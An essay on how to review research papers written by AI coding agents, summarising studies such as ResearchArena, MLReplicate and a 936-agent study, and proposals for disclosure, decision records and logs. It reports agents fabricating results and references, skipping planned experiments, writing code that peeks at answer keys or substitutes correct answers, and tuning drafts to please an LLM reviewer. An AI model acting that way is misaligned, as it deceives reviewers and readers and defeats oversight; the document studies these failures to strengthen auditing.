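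Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, examined what changes when reviewers can open the code and results. In their test, ResearchArena, three general coding agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, producing 117 papers at about $9 each.

An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, between its averages for 100 rejected ICLR papers (5.34) and 100 accepted ones (5.59). These scores are weak evidence that Claude Code matched human authors, because the AI reviewer barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. Human reviewers had given the same rejected papers an average of 5.02 and the accepted ones 6.54, a gap about six times as large.

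Zhang and colleagues also read each AI review and decided whether it amounted to an acceptance. By this measure, the AI reviewer accepted 76% of the accepted human papers, 52% of the rejected human papers and 41% of Claude Code's papers. Claude Code therefore ranked below rejected human papers, although the average scores from the same reviews had suggested parity.

The three agents then reviewed all 117 papers with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Average scores fell for each agent's papers, by 0.85 for Claude Code and 0.42 for Codex. The change of reviewers and instructions may explain some of the fall. But access to the files probably mattered too, because the two kinds of review disagreed about topics that need a graphics processor, where experiments are harder to run correctly. The manuscript-only reviewer scored Codex and Kimi Code higher on these topics than on the others,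 while reviewers with the files scored all three agents lower on them, though only slightly for Codex.

Two members of the team inspected every paper with its files. They found three main failure modes:

- **Fabricated results:** numbers or methods in the paper do not match the files, or the agent never ran a comparison that it reports.
- **Underpowered experiments:** the agent used one small dataset, one model or one random seed where the claim needed more.
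- **Mismatch between plan and execution:** the agent left out planned experiments or comparisons.

The table shows the share of each agent's 39 papers that had each problem. The team counted false references together with fabricated results, but the table lists them separately.

| Problem | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
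| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan not carried out | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Some of these categories are broad. A wrong setting counts as a mismatch, and a real reference with incorrect details counts as false. Codex had the fewest integrity problems partly because it attempted less, and it often presented its papers as pilot studies. A reviewer can usually see from the manuscript that a study is too small, but usually needs the files to find an invented number or an omitted experiment.

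Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. They also found that more powerful processors did not improve Codex's scores, so the weakness was probably in the design of the experiments.

### MLReplicate: human reviews of papers that AI accepted

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers screen papers before people read them. They turned eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025 into research specifications and gave these specifications to six systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist. The 48 attempts produced 45 manuscripts, eight of which were too short to review. Three AI reviewers accepted 10 of the other 37. Five of these came from Agent Laboratory and none from The AI Scientist-v2, even though human reviewers had accepted a workshop paper written by that system.

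Each of the 10 papers then went to three human reviewers, who mostly leaned towards rejection. They noted fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. The share of papers with such claims may differ, because one reviewer may notice a false claim that the other two miss.

Reviewers seem to have missed many fabricated results in papers by CycleResearcher. The system writes papers without running experiments, so any new experimental results in them must be invented. Yet only 33% of the reviews of its papers noted fabricated or unsupported claims, the lowest share among the four systems whose papers were reviewed. Some of its papers may have had no experiments to report, however, since two of the eight source papers argue for a position.

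The human and AI reviewers' overall ratings had a correlation of only 0.29. The correlation was higher for soundness (0.77) and significance (0.84), but ten papers are too few for precise estimates. People did not review the 27 papers that the AI reviewers rejected, so nobody knows how many of those were good. The human reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. Most of the systems used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the 59% is a poor guide to systems that use newer models.

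### The society of 936 agents

A much larger study, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of AlphaXiv, appeared as a preprint in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the preprint. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents operated by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. People provided the topics, hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments used open-weight models small enough that others could run the code to check the results.

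The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from. Audit agents recalculated main findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the agents copied their numbers correctly, but the experiments that produced them could still have been wrong.

One laboratory's agents founded a journal, where AI reviewers produced 1,408 reviews for less than four cents each. Reviewers who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all submissions had a hidden flaw, a paper that drew this objection would have a 52% chance (11/21) of having one, compared with 50% before review.

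Reading the code worked much better. When the reviewers were unavailable, the agent editor examined the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor's warning led another agent to check its own paper and withdraw it because benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. The paper had reported 91.7% accuracy, but a test without the leak gave 64.6%, which was too low to be statistically significant.

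Criticisms based on the text were still useful as leads. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. These tests overturned the main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. An editor who rejected papers because of major criticisms alone would therefore have been wrong about half the time.

Running code did not prevent errors of interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. That conclusion does not follow, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

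The agents' studies rarely introduced new ideas. The preprint compares 125 of their studies on continual learning, which concerns how models learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, with 166 human papers from major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A solution that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. The comparison favours the human papers because conferences select for novelty, and nobody had selected the agents' studies for it.

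A second comparison matched 202 agent studies with human preprints that no conference had selected. The human papers scored only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale, while the agent studies scored 2.01 points higher for rigour. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) described this as more rigorous research with far fewer new concepts. The evidence for greater rigour is weak because the two Gemini judges read only the text, and all 21 text-only judge configurations in the same project failed a basic test with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured replication process.

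How people organise the agents may also limit new ideas. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring.

### What reviewers can judge from a manuscript

An expert can often tell from a manuscript whether the research question matters and whether the conclusions go beyond the reported results. Determining what happened during the research requires evidence beyond the manuscript.

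| Question | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Is the question important? | The manuscript and knowledge of the field |
| Is the idea new? | The manuscript and a search of earlier work |
| Do the conclusions follow from the reported results? | The manuscript and knowledge of the methods |
| Did the experiments produce these numbers? | The code, logs and output files |
| Did the agent use the method it describes? | The code that it actually ran |
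| How many other results did it discard? | A complete trace, checked against an outside record |

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites 2026 figures from Luo and colleagues' auditing test, in which accuracy rose from 53.7% without the files to 81.5% with them. Salunkhe and colleagues similarly argue that developers of autonomous research systems evaluate them by reviewing manuscripts without checking whether the results hold.

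Reviewers can judge importance and novelty from a manuscript alone, but those judgments are not necessarily reliable. Zhang and colleagues left novelty out of their inspection because they considered it too subjective. Human reviewers also disagree with each other, and Schmidgall and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 66% for them on conference decisions, about the same as for an LLM reviewer.

### The need for a human baseline

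Human papers have many of the same faults as AI papers, so a high rate of faults in AI papers does not show that they are worse. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports that the papers in PaperBench fully specify only 45.4% of what experts say is needed to reproduce them. Iversen and colleagues' agent reported about seven mismatches between paper and code for each NeurIPS paper it could check.

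ResearchArena lacks this baseline for the most important check, which is comparing papers with their code. The 200 human papers went through only the manuscript review, so Codex's 5% mismatch rate might be lower than the human rate. The NeurIPS figure can't settle this because it is a count of all discrepancies, not the share of papers with a serious one.

A fair comparison would use human and AI papers on similar topics, hide who wrote them, and give reviewers the same kinds of files for both. Those files would probably have to be limited to code and data, since few human teams keep a full log of their work. The comparison would also select both sets of papers the same way, because accepted human papers have an unfair advantage over everything an agent writes, as an agent's best manuscripts do over ordinary human submissions.

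The baseline matters for deciding whether AI papers deserve more suspicion than human ones, but an invented result is a serious fault in either. Even if the error rates were equal, reviewers could have far more errors to find, because agents can write papers so cheaply. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that every publication system relies on authors to check their own work before reviewers check it again. A scientist who submits more AI papers than one person can check has skipped that first check, and a reviewer with only the manuscript cannot make up for it.

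## What authors and developers should disclose

Reviewers can examine an agent's code, logs and output files only if someone kept them and is willing to share them. Ding and colleagues surveyed work up to June 2026 and counted how often developers publish this material.

### What developers release now

The survey team screened 125 candidates and coded 26 of them from the full text. Two were studies or position papers, which left 24 systems that run. One coder read each paper, its appendix and any released code, and noted which stages of research the system covers, how autonomous it is, how its developers evaluated it and what they released. The coder also noted where people step in, how the system checks that an idea is new, and whether the developers explain how they selected their results.

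Developers had released code for 20 of the 24 systems and prompts for 17, but seeds or traces for only nine. That last figure may overstate disclosure, because publishing random seeds alone was enough to be counted. Developers of nine systems reported some check of novelty, but none had independent evidence that the check was reliable.

These figures come from a small sample of 24 systems that were not chosen at random. Even with a random sample of that size, the 95% interval would run from 21% to 57% around the 38% for seeds or traces, and from 64% to 93% around the 83% for code. Nineteen of the systems do AI or machine learning research, so the rates may not hold in biology or chemistry. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs.

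A second coder re-rated ten of the systems. The two coders agreed on 90% of the ratings for released material, 60% for novelty checks and for selection of results, and 50% for autonomy. The second coder read only abstracts, which often leave such details out, so the low agreement does not prove the first coder wrong. Still, the gap between code and traces is much better supported than the exact rate for novelty checks.

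### A checklist for reviewers

Ding and colleagues turned the survey into a checklist of eight disclosures. They measured how many systems meet the first five and proposed the other three.

| Disclosure | Minimum evidence | Error it can expose | Systems that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | A list of the points where people stepped in | Human work presented as the system's own | 88% |
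| Code | A repository with the scripts, data and software environment | A result that the code does not produce | 83% |
| Seeds or traces | A seed and a record of prompts, tool calls, model and outputs | A run that nobody can reconstruct | 38% |
| Novelty check | The literature searched, and a sample checked independently | A known idea presented as new | 38% |
| Selection of results | The number of attempts and the rule for choosing | A lucky result picked from many | 67% |
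| Baseline | Its source, its tuning budget and any changes to it | A gain over a weak competitor | Not measured |
| Independent reviewer | A judge other than the system that made the claim | A system that approves its own work | Not measured |
| Registered hypotheses | A plan with a timestamp | A question chosen because it was easy to score well on | Not measured |

The 88% for human involvement is the share of systems with at least one point where a person steps in. The other three run unaided once someone starts them, so they have no such point to list. The figure does not measure how fully developers report human work. In the workshop study by The AI Scientist-v2, for example, people chose both the ideas and the manuscripts, and readers need to know this to judge what the system did alone.

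Baselines deserve more attention than they usually get. If an agent tries 100 settings for its own method but runs the baseline once with default settings, its method may score higher only because of the extra tuning. The code may show the final settings of both methods without showing how many others the agent tried.

An independent reviewer would have helped with Agent Laboratory, which revised its drafts to score well with an LLM reviewer similar to the one that later evaluated them. However, the checklist has no item for invented references or dangerous uses of research, both of which the survey lists among the risks of these systems.

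### A record of decisions

A complete answer to the checklist could still leave out why a study took the direction it did. Trattner (2026) makes this point in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, published in PLOS Biology. AI systems now help decide what to study, but journals ask whether researchers used AI, not which choices it shaped. Trattner proposes keeping a short record during the work that would let others check those choices.

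UC OSPO Network's *Who Did the Thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which approaches it had suggested or which suggestions the researchers had accepted or rejected. Authors may be unable to supply these details later. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* warns that people who use AI informally at many stages of a project may not remember exactly how they used it.

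*TRACE* (Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite, 2026) presents software that keeps a similar record. For each piece of work, it stores what a researcher asked an agent to do, what the agent chose, what someone checked and who accepted the result. If an error turns up later, the team can find the work it affected. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite built the software and use it themselves, but they have not yet measured whether it improves research. They plan a pilot study.

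The entry below is an invented example for one choice. Its fields, which are not Trattner's, combine those in TRACE with a list of rejected alternatives.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which of 12 candidate genes to test first for heat tolerance in wheat |
| Date and person responsible | 14 October 2026, A. Larsen |
| Request to the agent | Rank the genes by the strength of published evidence (model version and link to the trace attached) |
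| Agent's choice | Gene F, with five supporting papers |
| Main alternatives | Gene C, ranked second; gene K, ranked ninth because few papers mention it |
| Check | Larsen read the five papers; four support the choice and one studied a different plant |
| Outcome | Larsen accepted gene F and added gene K, because a shortage of papers may only mean that nobody has looked |
| Reason to reconsider | Gene F does not respond to heat in the first trial |

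A critic can learn from this entry that the ranking favoured well-studied genes and that Larsen noticed this. An ordinary disclosure might include only the statement that "an AI agent helped to prioritise genes".

The record depends on the honesty and judgment of whoever keeps it. An agent can make thousands of choices in a run, and someone has to decide which to record. A choice that seemed trivial at the time, such as dropping a few outliers, may turn out to explain the result.

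### Full logs and agent-native packages

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the logs and code of autonomous systems, and they want someone to audit them. Logs helped their LLM judge detect poor choices of benchmark, metric and result. Code helped the judge further when an agent had implemented or evaluated a method wrongly. Requiring the full log prevents authors from choosing what to include, but the log can be enormous.

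In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu and colleagues propose something between a log and a paper. An agent-native research package is a folder of structured files that another agent can search and run. The readable paper becomes one view of its contents. The package has four layers:

- **Logic:** the claims, what would disprove each one, and the experiments meant to test it.
- **Code:** the programs, settings and software environment.
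- **Exploration:** a tree of questions, decisions, experiments, changes of direction and dead ends.
- **Evidence:** the raw results and logs behind the claims.

Software builds the package from the conversations between a researcher and an agent. At the end of each session, it extracts the important events and labels each with its source. A suggestion from the AI stays labeled as the AI's until the researcher confirms it.

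Submitted packages would go through automated checks before people review them. A program first confirms that every claim links to an experiment. An AI agent then judges whether the evidence fits the claims, and another agent reruns small versions of the main experiments without access to the reported results, so it cannot copy them. The package includes a written description of what would disprove a claim, but a program cannot run that description as a test. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) presents an add-on, ARATest, that attaches an executable check to each claim.

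Liu and colleagues compared agents given a package with agents given the ordinary paper and its code, if any. Agents answered 93.7% of 450 questions correctly with packages, compared with 72.4% without. On 15 papers, their weighted success rate at reproducing results was 64.4% with packages and 57.4% without.

Much of this advantage may come from extra information. The packages for published papers also drew on expert rubrics from PaperBench, which list details missing from the papers and were not available to the other agents. On questions whose answers were in the published papers, which are a fairer test, the gap was only 96.7% to 89.8%. Packages did not prevent fabrication, which occurred in one of the 15 runs with a package and two of the 15 without.

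Records of dead ends had mixed effects. On five tasks where an agent had to improve an existing program, the agent with the package always made useful progress sooner than the agent without it, in one case after nine minutes instead of more than six hours. But its final result was worse on two of the five. On one of these, it kept to a design recommended in the record, while the other agent found a better idea that wasn't in the record.

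| | Decision record | Agent-native package | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Important choices and the reasons for them | Claims, code, evidence and abandoned branches | Every model call, tool call, output and human instruction |
| Best use | Understanding why a study took its direction | Finding the evidence for a claim and rerunning it | Reconstructing what happened |
| Main weakness | Researchers choose what to write down | Software may drop or mislabel events | Few people can read it |

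*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* distinguishes a live log, which preserves the run as it happens, from a package assembled at the end. The package cannot replace the log, because someone may need the log to check how the package was made.

### What journals and research rules require

Journals differ less over disclosing autonomous agents than over disclosing AI writing tools. Leung (2026) explains in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* that JMIR Publications, a publisher of digital health journals, wants authors to name specific AI tools in the methods section. The Journal of the American College of Cardiology does not require AI disclosures, but Turner (2026) reports in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* that its editor still expects AI used to conduct research to appear in the methods. An agent that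 ran the experiments would therefore belong in the methods section under either policy.

A disclosure that only names the agent does not show readers what it did. *Disclosure is not documentation* notes that a brief statement can satisfy a journal's policy and still leave the workflow undocumented. It contrasts such statements with a study that recorded the model, the dates of use, the prompts, the repeated sessions and the raw data.

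Most publishers and journals do not accept AI systems as authors, though Agents4Science did so by design. In the United States, federal policy allows an institution to find research misconduct when someone acted recklessly, even without intent. This could apply to a scientist who publishes an agent's invented data without looking at it.

A common disclosure standard is still in development. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) describes three rounds of consultation, with support from the Committee on Publication Ethics and an international association of publishers. Draft principles from the International Science Council (2026) call for a structured statement of what AI was used for and how it may have influenced the results, with less detail for minor assistance than for AI that replaces a researcher's decisions.

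Authors currently have to guess how much disclosure is enough. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), a study of journal editors in health professions education, found that the editors' expectations were unclear. It advises authors to disclose when in doubt, and advises journals to make clear that they will not punish authors for disclosing.

### Who answers for the work

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock argue that an agent cannot bear the moral responsibility of an author, and compare it to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage, but we hold the parent responsible, because the parent understood the duty to supervise. Similarly, an agent can cause an error in a paper, but in their view current agents neither understand moral duties nor have any motivation of their own to follow them.

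Scientists who use an agent have to answer for the work after publication, which includes sharing data, correcting errors and responding to accusations of misconduct. They would also be asked to disclose the agent's version and training data. Few users of commercial models could disclose the training data, because developers rarely describe it in full.

Pennock and colleagues also discuss scholars who disagree. Levy argues that authorship does not require responsibility. Earp and co-authors consider a study in which an agent did nearly everything and no person did enough to qualify as an author. Floridi would focus less on who produced a text, which is often impossible to tell, than on who answers for it. Under that approach, an AI system could be named as an author while people remained answerable for the text.

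The missing author is the hardest case for the traditional rule. Pennock and colleagues reply that people should contribute more from the start, or at least audit the data or reproduce the experiments. This would improve many studies, but it doesn't settle who should get credit when people haven't done so. Floridi's position shows that credit can be separated from accountability. Whoever gets the credit, a named person still has to answer for the results, and can do so only with a usable record.

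### Objections to disclosure

A peer reviewer can't read a million log lines, because even at one second per line it would take about 278 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* argues that logging every interaction is neither practical nor necessary, but that researchers should be able to say which models they used and for what purpose, how they checked the output, and what human judgment they applied.

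This is a good argument against making reviewers read everything, but a weaker one against keeping the log. A log costs little to store, and a reviewer can use it to check only a few important claims, such as a numerical comparison or a claim of novelty. Random checks also work well when errors are common. If a tenth of a long paper's claims do not match their evidence, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one mismatch (1 − 0.9²⁰).

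AI auditors can search further, but readers then have to trust another AI system. Tomašev and colleagues warn that experts may be unable to understand long agent logs, and that relying mainly on agent-native packages could obstruct human oversight in sensitive fields. They recommend that these packages accompany a readable report.

Confidentiality is a stronger reason to limit publication. Redaction, encryption and auditor-only access can protect much of the sensitive information in a log, but a company may still treat the prompts that make its system work as trade secrets. A company that lets no outsider see its evidence can still publish, but readers have good reason to give its claims less weight.

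The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure burdens honest authors. Turner points out that they have to explain themselves, while dishonest authors can leave the box unticked, and no text detector can reconstruct how a paper was written. Disclosure may also make reviewers suspicious of sound work. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) adds that vague and demanding rules lead authors to hide their AI use.

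In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. The essay opens with its own disclosure, which names the model, lists four tasks it helped with and states that a person wrote all the text. This disclosure is only two sentences long, so a useful one need not be a heavy burden, but readers have only the author's word that it is accurate.

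The objection is strongest against rules that rely on such statements. A journal could instead ask every author for the code and data behind the main claims, whether or not they used AI. Authors could not avoid this requirement by hiding their use of an agent, and honest users of AI would not be singled out. Rules that require agent logs are easier to evade, because an author can deny using an agent.

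### A minimum package in three tiers

The table combines these sources with the methods for protecting and auditing records, and is not an existing standard. Each tier adds to the one before it. A safety-critical result is one that could injure people if wrong, such as an estimate of a drug's safe dose.

| | Exploratory analysis | Published claim | Safety-critical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | Model, version, purpose and how someone checked the output | A statement in the methods section of what the agent did and where people stepped in | The name of the person who approved each stage |
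| Decisions | Brief notes on main choices and dead ends | A decision record, the number of attempts and the rule for selecting results | A plan lodged with an outside party before the run, with reasons for every change |
| Evidence | Saved code, data and settings | Files that reproduce the main results, with a link from each main claim to its evidence | Raw measurements, calibration records and a replication with new data |
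| Trace | Kept by the team | Available to editors and auditors, and public where possible | Held by an outside custodian and compared with records the agent cannot alter |
| Check | A person reviews anything the team will rely on | Someone outside the team reruns the main result and checks a sample of claims | Independent experts audit the full record before anyone acts on the result |

The first tier should take little time because software can save most of it automatically. The third tier is expensive and draws partly on the rules for regulated laboratories.

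A team often does not know at the start which tier a project will need. An exploratory analysis may produce the main claim of a paper a year later, when nobody can recreate a missing trace. Saving the full trace from the first model call is therefore worthwhile even in early work, and the team can decide later how much of it to share.
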